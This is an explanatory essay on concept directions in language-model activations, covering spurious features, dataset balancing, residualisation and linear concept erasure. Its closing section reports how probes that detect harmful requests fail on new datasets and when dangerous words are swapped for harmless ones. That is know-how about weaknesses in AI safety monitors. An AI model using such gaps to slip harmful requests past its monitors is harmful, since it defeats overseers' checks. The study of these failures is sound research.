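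"Not" also belongs in more than one row. "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open", and without "not" the contradiction disappears. But people who write contradictions for a dataset often negate the original sentence because it is easy, so "not" appears more often than it would in contradictions from elsewhere. The difference in how often "not" appears in contradictions and in other examples therefore comes partly from the word's meaning and partly from how people wrote the examples, and balancing removes both parts.

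### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, proposed measuring how much a label depends on a feature with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let xᵢ be the feature, y the label, and "rest" everything else in the text. Let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label the text would have if someone set the feature to xᵢ.

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

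PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, rest, Y = y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, rest, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over texts to get one PN and one PS for each feature and label.

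Their examples come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. Entailed hypotheses often repeat many words from the premise. To see whether the label depends on this overlap, take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which it entails. Joshi and colleagues change one word at a time:

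| Altered hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

Three of the four replacements change the label, which gives a rough PN estimate of 0.75 for this pair. The exact figure depends on how the replacements are chosen. Synonyms would mostly preserve the entailment, but a random word that fits the sentence is rarely a synonym. Joshi and colleagues therefore conclude that word overlap has a high PN for entailment.

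Word overlap has a probability of sufficiency (PS) well below 1 for entailment, because a hypothesis such as "The doctor paid the actor" can take all its words from the premise without being entailed by it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so a feature is entirely non-spurious only if it produces the label in any context. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature in language. By this definition, "not" is spurious for contradiction even though a reader needs it to recognize the contradiction. They therefore divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, which also have a low probability of necessity (PN), and necessary ones, which have a high PN.

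A feature's PN varies a good deal between examples, which the averages don't show. "Not" has a high PN when it directly negates the premise. But if the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she says angrily, "This will not work!", "not" has a lower PN because her anger already contradicts the premise. A film title usually doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

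PN and PS also don't distinguish two of the four kinds of covariate. Exclamation marks, an artefact, and roses, an effect, both score near zero because neither changes the label. They can be told apart only from the history of the dataset. PS also depends on the contrast class. If the texts without the label are newspaper articles, giving them fourteen lines produces no sonnets, so PS is zero. If they are sonnets with one line deleted, PS is close to 1.

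### What happened when researchers balanced and erased features

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the usual remedies work equally well for irrelevant and necessary features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on MNLI, a large collection of inference examples. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks. They added it to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, choosing them so that 90 per cent were labelled neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap, which counted as high if more than 80 per cent of the words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, and low if fewer than 20 per cent did.

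For the balancing test, they selected examples so that all labels were equally common with and without the feature, then trained the model on one group and tested it on both. With exclamation marks, accuracy was similar whichever group the model had trained on. But models trained on examples with high word overlap did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data.

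Joshi and colleagues explain this by the different knowledge that the two groups require. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires knowing that two words mean the same, while inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowing about Canada. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers planted the exclamation marks, so the two groups of examples in that test probably differed little in other ways. The overlap groups came from natural text and differed in many ways. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect whether a feature was planted or natural, regardless of its PN.

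The second experiment used iterative null-space projection to erase each feature from the model's activations. This method trains a linear probe to predict the feature, projects out the direction the probe used, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict the feature. For word overlap, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at around 300 rounds, and so did accuracy on the inference task. Joshi and colleagues measured task accuracy on the most affected examples, those with high overlap but no entailment. Erasing the exclamation-mark feature had no significant effect on the task. Up to 300 projections can remove a large share of the activations' 1,024 dimensions, so some loss of task accuracy would be unsurprising, but the punctuation result makes it less likely that this fully explains the drop.

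Balancing the training data did not erase word overlap from the model. Joshi and colleagues used a measure called compression, which is higher when a probe can recover a feature more easily. Selecting balanced data lowered compression from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks but barely changed it for word overlap (3.5 to 3.6). Two other debiasing methods left the exclamation marks about as easy to recover as before (42.9 and 48.5), so debiasing does not always cause such a drop.

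Joshi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment, training simple networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, and the symbol "2" had no influence on it. In the other, the presence of a "2" reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between "2" and the label, the symbol became harder to recover from networks trained on the first task. It remained easy to recover from networks trained on the second, even with no correlation, because computing the label still required it.

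These experiments changed the model's training data, whereas balancing a contrast dataset changes only the vector, not the model. The erasure test is closer to the way researchers use projection on concept directions. The accuracy figures are also dated. RoBERTa-large is far smaller than current models, and Joshi and colleagues expected large language models to do better because they represent more kinds of sentence well and can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their definitions of PN and PS concern the labels of texts, so they don't depend on the model.

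It is also hard to measure how much a model relies on a necessary feature. To test whether the model predicts entailment from overlap alone, researchers need examples with high overlap and no entailment, which they can only get by changing something else. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2 per cent of such examples in HANS, a test set built for this purpose, and on 93.6 per cent of those in MNLI. HANS uses passives and words such as "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

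### Correlation is neither required nor enough

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues drew a similar distinction a year earlier in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature if its output would be the same had the feature been different. In one example, a model predicts how many people will mark a product review as helpful, and the analyst wants it to ignore whether the review is positive. Positive reviews may get more helpful votes because books get both kinder reviews and more helpful votes than clothes do. They may also get more because enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful.

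Veitch and colleagues call the association between sentiment and helpfulness purely spurious only if there is no such second route. More exactly, given the sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment does not affect, the rest of the text must add no information about the label. When that condition fails, invariance leads to a form of overcontrol, because the predictor has to ignore the extra detail in enthusiastic reviews even if detail predicts helpfulness everywhere.

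Veitch and colleagues also tested negation words in MNLI, using BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. One penalty pushed the model to make the same mix of predictions with and without negation, and another did this only among examples with the same true label. The second penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the first brought no improvement. They had predicted this because the annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so the label influenced the text. The result also makes sense if "not" is a constitutive feature of many contradictions, because a model that has to predict contradiction equally often with and without "not" must then get some examples wrong.

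Researchers usually notice covariates by their class gaps, but Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a feature with a gap of zero can still matter. He was responding to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. His counterexamples are restaurant reviews in which sentiment depends on a verb and an adjective, but not on the food.

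Suppose that 40 of 50 pizza reviews are positive and 40 of 50 sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label well, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change a review's sentiment. Now suppose that 100 reviews are spread evenly over four combinations:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | Positive (25) | Negative (25) |
| "isn't" | Negative (25) | Positive (25) |

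"Isn't" and "delicious" each appear in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so neither word has a class gap. But changing either one reverses the sentiment of any review in the table.

Balancing does no harm in this case. The vectors for the individual words drop out of d, but any representation the model has of their combined meaning remains, and a sentiment direction should track that meaning. Erasing "isn't" from the activations would do harm, because the model could no longer tell the two rows apart.

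Such a perfect balance is rare because it requires negation in exactly half of the reviews of each class, and a more complex grammar adds more such conditions. In ordinary text, therefore, nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that no statistic can identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the subject. Even his causal criterion treats "isn't" and "delicious" alike, although most people would call only "delicious" a sentiment word.

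### Concepts with no required feature

Some concepts don't require any single feature the way a sonnet requires fourteen lines. Philosophers call these cluster concepts, and a thing falls under one if it has enough of the features on a list. For example, suppose a story counts as a fairy tale if it has at least three of five features: magic, royalty, a talking animal, "once upon a time" and a happy ending.

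Suppose that every fairy tale in a dataset has exactly four of these five features and that the other stories have at most one. Removing one feature from a fairy tale still leaves three, so the label stays the same and PN is zero. Adding one feature to another story gives it at most two, so PS is also zero. Each feature therefore gets the same scores as the exclamation marks, even though removing all five would leave no fairy tale. A researcher can avoid this mistake by replacing features in groups, because removing any two from a fairy tale leaves only two and changes its label.

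Balancing one feature at a time can also mislead the researcher. Every fairy tale has at least three of the features and every other story has at most two, so the average number of features per story must differ by at least one between the two groups. If the researcher balances four of the features, the remaining one must account for the whole difference, so every fairy tale in the balanced dataset has it and no other story does. If that feature is a happy ending, the "fairy tale" direction becomes a direction for happy endings. Balancing a different four would produce a direction for magic or for talking animals.

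Clara's case looks similar. She can skip Mass and still count as a Catholic because she has other features of one, so an estimate of PN from people like her would be low. Mass could still be part of Catholicism, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest. Listing the features is also difficult, because knowing that a concept is a bundle of features doesn't tell us which ones it contains. Weinberger raises this objection to Sen and Wasow, and it applies to cluster concepts in general.

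### PN and PS need an agreed label

Estimating PN or PS requires someone to label the altered texts, which Joshi and colleagues note is expensive because a person at least has to read them. It also assumes that people agree on what the label means. Almost everyone will accept that "The actor paid the doctor" does not entail "The actor liked the doctor", but people disagree more about what counts as a sonnet. Many readers call the sixteen-line poems in George Meredith's *Modern Love* (1862) sonnets. A critic who agrees with them will sometimes keep the label when a fourteen-line sonnet gains two lines, so the PN of having fourteen lines is below 1 for that critic, while it is exactly 1 for a critic who insists on fourteen lines.

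Neither critic made a measurement error, and more poems would not make their estimates agree. Averaging the two estimates would only show how the participating critics were divided. The same can happen with a concept such as harmfulness. Two teams that define it differently may label the same altered request differently. One team may then find a high PN for a word that has a low PN under the other team's definition, and the two teams may balance different covariates as a result.

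## What is left of a concept after the shared part is removed?

Two teams that define harmfulness differently may balance different covariates and so end up with different residual directions. They could avoid deciding which features belong to the concept by balancing every feature of the texts, so that none predicts the label on its own. Researchers who build language datasets have worked out the drawbacks of this approach, and psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about a similar problem with test scores.

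### Balancing every word, then every pair

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in datasets testing whether a model understands language, no single feature should give any information about the label. The paper calls tasks that meet this standard competency problems. With two labels, half of the texts containing any given word must then have one label and half the other. In the paper's example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also follow "not" or express sarcasm, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment.

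Real datasets miss this standard as soon as the people collecting them have any preference. Suppose a collector starts from a balanced pool and throws away a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). A mild preference of r = 0.1 gives 52.6 per cent. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the expected share unchanged but makes the deviation from 50 per cent easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, an older inference dataset than MNLI, at a significance level strict enough for 28,000 simultaneous tests. At that level, and with two labels, a word with r = 0.1 would not be flagged if it occurred 1,000 times but would be if it occurred 10,000 times. A researcher who balanced every flagged word would therefore balance more words in a larger dataset,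 even though their meanings would be the same.

Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to classify film reviews. In a footnote, they also decline to count one grammatical correlation as an artefact. In a sentence with "have" and a phrase beginning with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun rather than the verb. So even with a rule against all simple correlations, someone who knows the language has to decide which ones are exempt.

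Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the rule also covers too little. If context can overturn a single word, it can overturn a pair. They imagine a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. A model can still label all four correctly by memorising the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. By the same reasoning, the researcher should balance pairs too.

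To show what follows, Schwartz and Stanovsky use XOR, a function of two symbols that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

| Input | Original label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the four original XOR examples, neither symbol predicts the label on its own, as with the words in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. The two symbols together determine the label, so a model can learn the function. The pairs are not balanced, because "0 1" always has the label 1. To balance them, the researcher must add each input again with the opposite label. Every input then has both labels, and no model can do better than chance.

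The difference of means, d, is also exactly zero, whatever the model represents, because both classes now contain the same four inputs and therefore have equal average activations. The same holds for longer texts. If the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn.

Nobody balances a contrast dataset this thoroughly. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and helps models to generalise, but they leave open whether any level of balancing can remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal. They also doubt that researchers should want such a level, because readers rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had unlearned this because of the exceptions would understand less. They take the opposite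 view of social stereotypes, because there the default itself causes the harm. This distinction comes from their judgement about the two correlations, which could be equally strong in the data.

### Matching on one feature unmatches others

Researchers usually balance a few covariates by selecting texts, and this changes the dataset in ways they did not plan. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this problem systematic unmatching in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design* (1970). When two groups differ on some variable, the cases a researcher can match on it are often unusual members of their group. Whatever made them unusual on that variable may also make them unusual on others.

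Suppose a dataset contains 100 true answers, 60 of them long, and 100 lies. Of the lies, 80 are improvised and 20 are rehearsed, and 8 of the improvised lies and 16 of the rehearsed ones are long. To match the true answers on length, a researcher keeps all 24 long lies and a random 16 of the 76 short ones, so that both classes are 60 per cent long. About 17 of the 40 remaining lies are rehearsed, which raises the rehearsed share from 20 per cent to about 42 per cent. If none of the true answers is rehearsed, matching on length roughly doubles the difference in rehearsal between the classes. The new d contains less of the length vector and more of whatever vector goes with rehearsed speech.

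The researcher could instead keep all the lies and discard long true answers. The remaining true answers would then be unrepresentative, perhaps because short true answers mostly reply to simple questions. Discarding some answers from each group makes both somewhat unrepresentative. These problems don't arise if the remaining causes of length are unrelated to the activations in both classes, but a researcher can only check the causes that somebody recorded.

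Meehl's point applies whether length is a confounder or a mediator. Even when controlling for length is justified, the lies that remain are a biased sample. A direction derived from them may detect prepared stories well but miss the short evasions that make up most of the lies in the original dataset.

### Residual scores in psychology

Statisticians can keep every case and subtract from each score the part that the covariate predicts. Psychologists call this partialling, and the remainder is a residual score. If the score and the covariate correlate at r, the residual keeps 1 − r² of the original variance and correlates with the original score at √(1 − r²). For r = 0.5 that correlation is 0.87, so the residual seems to stay close to the original score.

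In *The Perils of Partialling*, Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) examined how much residual scores resemble the originals, using data from 696 men in a minimum-security prison. They used three questionnaires or checklists, each with two related subscales. One measures aggression and separates proactive aggression, such as using force to get money, from reactive aggression, such as hitting someone who teases you. The other two measure psychopathy. For every subscale, Lynam and colleagues recorded its relations with 14 or 16 other measures, mostly of personality, before and after partialling out the other subscale. They then calculated the similarity between the two sets of relations, where 1 means they were identical and a value near 0 means they had nothing in common.

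| Subscale | Correlation with its partner | Similarity of original and residual |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive aggression | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Reactive aggression | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Childhood psychopathy scale, callousness | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Childhood psychopathy scale, impulsivity | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Adult psychopathy checklist, Factor 1 (callous personality) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Adult psychopathy checklist, Factor 2 (antisocial lifestyle) | 0.50 | 0.98 |

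Partialling reduced the similarity between the two kinds of aggression from 0.98, which made them almost indistinguishable, to 0.02. Each original scale was therefore more like the other original scale than like its own residual. Partialling also changed the content of proactive aggression. The original score went with fearlessness and had no significant relation to coldheartedness, while the residual went with coldheartedness and had no relation to fearlessness. Reporting that proactive aggression goes with both traits would therefore be inaccurate for either score.

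The last two rows are the most useful for concept directions. Both factors of the adult checklist lost the same quarter of their variance, and both residuals correlate at 0.87 with the originals. One kept nearly all of its relations with other measures and the other kept hardly any. The formula for a regression with two standardised predictors explains how this can happen. If the predictors correlate with an outcome at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, the coefficient of the first is

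β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose r₁ = 0.1, r₂ = 0.3 and r₁₂ = 0.5. Then β₁ is (0.1 − 0.15)/0.75, or about −0.07, so a weak positive relation has become a weak negative one. The other predictor's coefficient is 0.33, close to its original 0.3. Fearlessness followed this pattern. It had a weak, nonsignificant positive relation with Factor 1 and a clear negative relation with the residual, although many theories of psychopathy hold that psychopaths are fearless.

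These similarity figures have limits. Lynam and colleagues compared unstandardised coefficients, so measures with a wider range of scores count for more. Some subscales were unreliable, and the childhood scale was used on adults. The researchers chose highly correlated subscales because they expected the problem to be worst there, so the study shows how much a residual can differ from the original, but not how much it usually does.

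Lynam and colleagues also give an example where partialling helped. A test of mechanical ability predicted trainees' flying performance better once researchers controlled for verbal ability. The trainees had to read the test's instructions, so part of each mechanical score measured reading. The shared part was a nuisance here, like the topic skew in the AxBench experiment. For psychopathy, however, the shared part may be the callous and egocentric core that makes both factors measures of psychopathy.

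### The dispute over partialling

Lynam and colleagues allow partialling, but ask researchers to decide whether a conclusion is about the original construct or the residual, and to report the unadjusted relations alongside the adjusted ones. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, concluding from a review and two simulations that partialling is ill-advised with rare exceptions, and that it is better to define and measure constructs so that it isn't needed. *Rethinking the control of nuisance variables in theory testing* had already argued that the shared variance is often the better test of a theory.

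Perfectionists set themselves very high standards, and they also worry about mistakes and what others think of them. These two tendencies are correlated. Andrew Hill argued in 2014 that if researchers partial out the worrying, or remove it statistically, the remaining striving is no longer perfectionism and looks more like ordinary ambition. Joachim Stoeber and Patrick Gaudreau defended partialling in a 2017 reply. They argued that the two tendencies often have opposite relations with wellbeing, which their overlap hides, and that partialling shows what each contributes on its own.

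I think both sides can be right here, because they want to know different things.

The adjusted coefficient estimates how well striving predicts wellbeing among people who worry equally. It isn't enough on its own to show how perfectionists fare, because they seldom strive without worrying. Keeping the original name for the residual is therefore misleading. A "lying" direction built from data balanced for length, detail and hedging may work well for lies that match true answers in all three respects, but poorly for lies as people usually tell them.

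A recent study, *Perils of Partialing*, tested whether clinical, social and personality psychologists could work out what a residual measures from the two constructs involved. The psychologists estimated how residual variables would relate to basic personality traits, using pairs such as anxiety and depression. They were poor at this overall, and their accuracy varied with how strongly the original variables correlated and how much partialling had changed them. A researcher who guesses what remains of a harmfulness direction after subtracting a vocabulary direction probably has less to go on than these specialists, who were working with familiar concepts.

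### Noise stays behind

Partialling also makes scores less reliable. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that does not come from random error, so a score with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8 has 0.8 of genuine variance and 0.2 of error. If the score correlates at 0.7 with a covariate measured without error, the covariate accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance, all of it genuine because random error is unrelated to the covariate. The residual keeps 0.31 of genuine variance and the full 0.2 of error, so its reliability is 0.31/0.51, or about 0.61. If the covariate is also only 0.8 reliable and the observed correlation is still 0.7, some of the covariate's error enters the residual too, and the residual's reliability falls to about 0.42.

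The same arithmetic applies to directions. Suppose that a researcher computes a direction twice from separate samples of texts and the two unit vectors have a cosine of s. Both have a cosine of r with a covariate's direction. After projecting out the covariate, the cosine between the two residual directions is

(s − r²) / (1 − r²)

With s = 0.8 and r = 0.7 this is again 0.61. The loss can be severe for small samples. The story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues had cosines of about 0.43 between samples of eight stories per class and about 0.92 with 128 stories. If each vector had a cosine of 0.6 with some covariate, projecting out the covariate would lower these cosines to about 0.11 and 0.88. The direction from eight stories would then be almost entirely noise, though the researcher could still rescale it to full length.

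Noise in the covariate causes the opposite error, too little control. Some covariates, such as length in words, can be measured exactly, but others, such as formality, depend on a rater. Suppose that a probe's score and the lie label each correlate at 0.7 with a text's true formality and have no other connection. They then correlate at 0.49 with each other. Controlling for true formality reduces this to zero, but controlling for a rating with reliability 0.8 leaves a correlation of 0.16. With 1,000 texts, that is about five standard errors from zero, so the researcher would probably conclude that the probe detects something about lying beyond formality. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found false positive rates approaching 100 per cent in some conditions of this kind, with the highest rates at large sample sizes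 and moderate reliability.

One adjustment can therefore result in both mistakes. Adjusting for a rough formality rating may remove part of the effect that lying has on a text and still leave some of the formality that came from careless data collection.

### The geometry of projection

Let d and u be unit vectors for the concept and the covariate, with cosine r. Projection gives

d′ = d − ru

The squared length of d′ is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so its length is √(1 − r²). This is also the cosine between d′ and d.

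| Cosine of d and u | Length of the residual | Angle between residual and original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 17° |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 72° |

Most of the vector's length is left at r = 0.6, but less than a third is left at r = 0.95. If the estimate of u is off by 10 degrees towards a direction unrelated to either vector, that direction makes up about a fifth of the residual's squared length at r = 0.95, compared with less than 2 per cent at r = 0.6. Researchers often rescale a direction to unit length before they use it, which hides how much of it was removed.

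Removing the shared part also changes how the direction relates to other features. If v is the vector for a third feature, the residual's dot product with it is d·v − r(u·v). With d·v = 0.1, u·v = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the result is −0.05. A lie score that rose slightly with hedging, for example, would now fall slightly with it, just as the sign changed for fearlessness.

It is tempting to use the cosine to decide whether projection is safe. A low cosine does limit the damage to the vector, but a high one doesn't show whether the shared part was nuisance or concept. Let u be (1, 0) and d be (0.6, 0.8), and consider two histories:

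| | Concept's own vector | Added by careless collection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overlap is an artefact | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8), the concept's vector exactly |
| The overlap is part of the concept | (0.6, 0.8) | nothing | (0, 0.8), which is 37° from the concept's vector |

The researcher sees only d and u, which are the same in both rows. The shared part could also be a mixture of concept and artefact, and the concept's own component along u could even be negative, hidden by a larger artefact. In the AxBench experiment, projection succeeded at a cosine of 0.849 because the researchers had planted the topic skew and knew where the overlap came from. The same cosine between a refusal direction and a direction for apologetic phrasing would not justify projection.

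### When the erased direction is the wrong one

So far we have assumed that u is the correct direction for the covariate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may find a wrong direction even under ideal conditions. They studied iterative null-space projection, the method Joshi and colleagues used to erase word overlap, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the direction it finds. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's profession.

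An invented example with four people shows the mechanism. The first coordinate of each activation represents profession and the second gender:

| Person | Activation | After projecting out the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Man, profession A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, profession B | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Woman, profession A | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Woman, profession B | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the nearest people are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that adds the two coordinates also classifies everyone correctly, but its nearest people are 1.41 units away. Many probes are trained to maximize this margin, so training produces the probe that adds the coordinates. Its direction gives equal weight to profession and gender. When the researcher projects it out, the profession coordinates of the man and the woman in profession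 A change from 1 each to 0 and 2, respectively. A classifier that relies on profession alone now treats them differently because of their gender, which it did not do before.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the other feature also separates the cases closest to the ideal boundary. It happens in the table even though gender and profession are uncorrelated, so balancing them isn't enough to prevent it. The difference of means does better here because the men average (0, 2) and the women (0, −2), so it points exactly along gender. As the linear model predicts, it would tilt towards profession only if one profession made up a larger share of the men than of the women.

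Kumar and colleagues then tested real models. They trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the unwanted feature, so the classifiers could not learn to use it, and erasing it should not have reduced their accuracy. In one test, the classifier had to recognise contradictions in MNLI, and the unwanted feature was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Repeated projection reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. On two collections of tweets, where the unwanted features were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent (chance was 50 per cent). In a synthetic task, it fell to chance at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was higher.

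Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one setting of the synthetic task, when accuracy began to drop, changing the unwanted feature in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, though it had hardly affected the classifier before.

A drop in performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model was using the erased feature. This also weakens Joshi and colleagues' result for word overlap, although erasing their exclamation mark feature, which also correlated with a label, did not significantly reduce performance. The theorem is limited too, because it assumes that each dimension of the activation belongs either to the task or to the unwanted feature. Such a division may not exist for negation and contradiction, since "not" is part of what makes many contradictions contradictory.

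### Erasing one label while protecting another

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that tries to remove a feature without harming a chosen task. SPLICE extends LEACE, an earlier method that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the unwanted feature while changing the activations as little as possible. SPLICE adds the condition that the covariance between the activations and a second, protected label must stay exactly the same.

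It does this with an oblique projection, which moves points along one direction onto a line or plane that need not be at right angles to it. In two dimensions, let the unwanted direction be (1, 0) and the protected one (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so the protected vector shrinks to (0, 0.8). An oblique projection sends a point (x, y) to (0.75y, y). The unwanted vector goes to zero and (0.6, 0.8) stays where it was. (SPLICE also rescales the activations beforehand so that they vary equally in all directions, which can change which directions count as overlapping.)

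The first coordinate of the result is now 0.75 times the second. The protected vector has its old length again, but the information that x carried is gone. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained on the projected activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions whichever of these projections is used. How much linear information is lost therefore depends only on what the projection removes.

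The choice does matter when the rest of the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested this with sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", which Llama models had to continue. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. For each kind of information they estimated how much a one-unit rise in its score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A multiplier of 1 means no influence. All the methods reduced the stereotype multiplier from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. Their effects on the factual multiplier differed:

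| Model | Before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE in every model, but it raised the multiplier by more than half in the two older models and lowered it by nearly a third in the newest. Preserving a covariance in the activations therefore does not guarantee that the model will use it in the same way.

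The method also works only if the two directions differ, because no projection can erase one and keep the other when they coincide. When they nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.95, the oblique projection in the two-dimensional example replaces the first coordinate with about three times the second, which also triples any noise in the second coordinate. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort activations badly and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. They also have no theory of when protecting the covariance helps.

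A more basic difficulty for overcontrol is that SPLICE does not separate overlap that belongs to the concept from overlap that is an artefact. Suppose a researcher uses it to erase length while protecting the label "lie". The covariance of activations with a two-valued label is proportional to d, the raw difference of means, so protecting the label leaves d unchanged. This is what the researcher wanted if lying made the lies short, but if they were short because a quiz asked for one-line replies, SPLICE protects the artefact along with the concept. The researcher can choose a better label to protect, but only after deciding which part of the overlap belongs to lying.

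## Is the vocabulary of harmful requests part of harmfulness?

For harmful requests, the disputed overlap is mostly in the vocabulary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, concluded that probes for harmful requests learn two superficial patterns, the requests' phrasing and their alarming words, rather than harmfulness itself. Their evidence about phrasing is strong, but the alarming words need different treatment because they are often what makes a request harmful.

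### Probes that failed outside their own dataset

Wang and colleagues ran seven public collections of harmful requests, and several of ordinary instructions and questions, through models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a standard classifier on the last layer's activation at the final token. Its accuracy was above 98 per cent when the training and test texts came from the same collections.

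They then tested the probes on collections they had not trained on. On Dolly, which contains only ordinary instructions, the probes were still right 79 to 95 per cent of the time. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, they were right between 0 and 43 per cent of the time, which means they labelled most of these requests harmless.

Some of this collapse may come from the cut-off. A probe can score every harmful request above every harmless one and still misclassify every harmful one, if all the scores in the new collection fall below the cut-off set on the old one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided this problem by measuring AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). They trained on all but one of 13 benchmarks and tested on the remaining one. A plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached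 0.81 on HarmBench. Their probes had more varied training data, so the comparison is loose, but 0.81 is well above guessing. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Using only 100 examples per class, the researchers found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models and on three held-out benchmarks. But the direction depended on how they read the activations. The difference of means at the last token was almost at right angles to the difference of means after taking the maximum over all tokens, and projecting out the first left the second nearly intact. Good performance on new benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a direction is the only one for harmfulness.

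### Swapping the dangerous words

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests and leave the rest of each sentence unchanged, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell from at least 98.6 per cent on the original data to between 8 and 37 per cent on the swapped texts, across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones.

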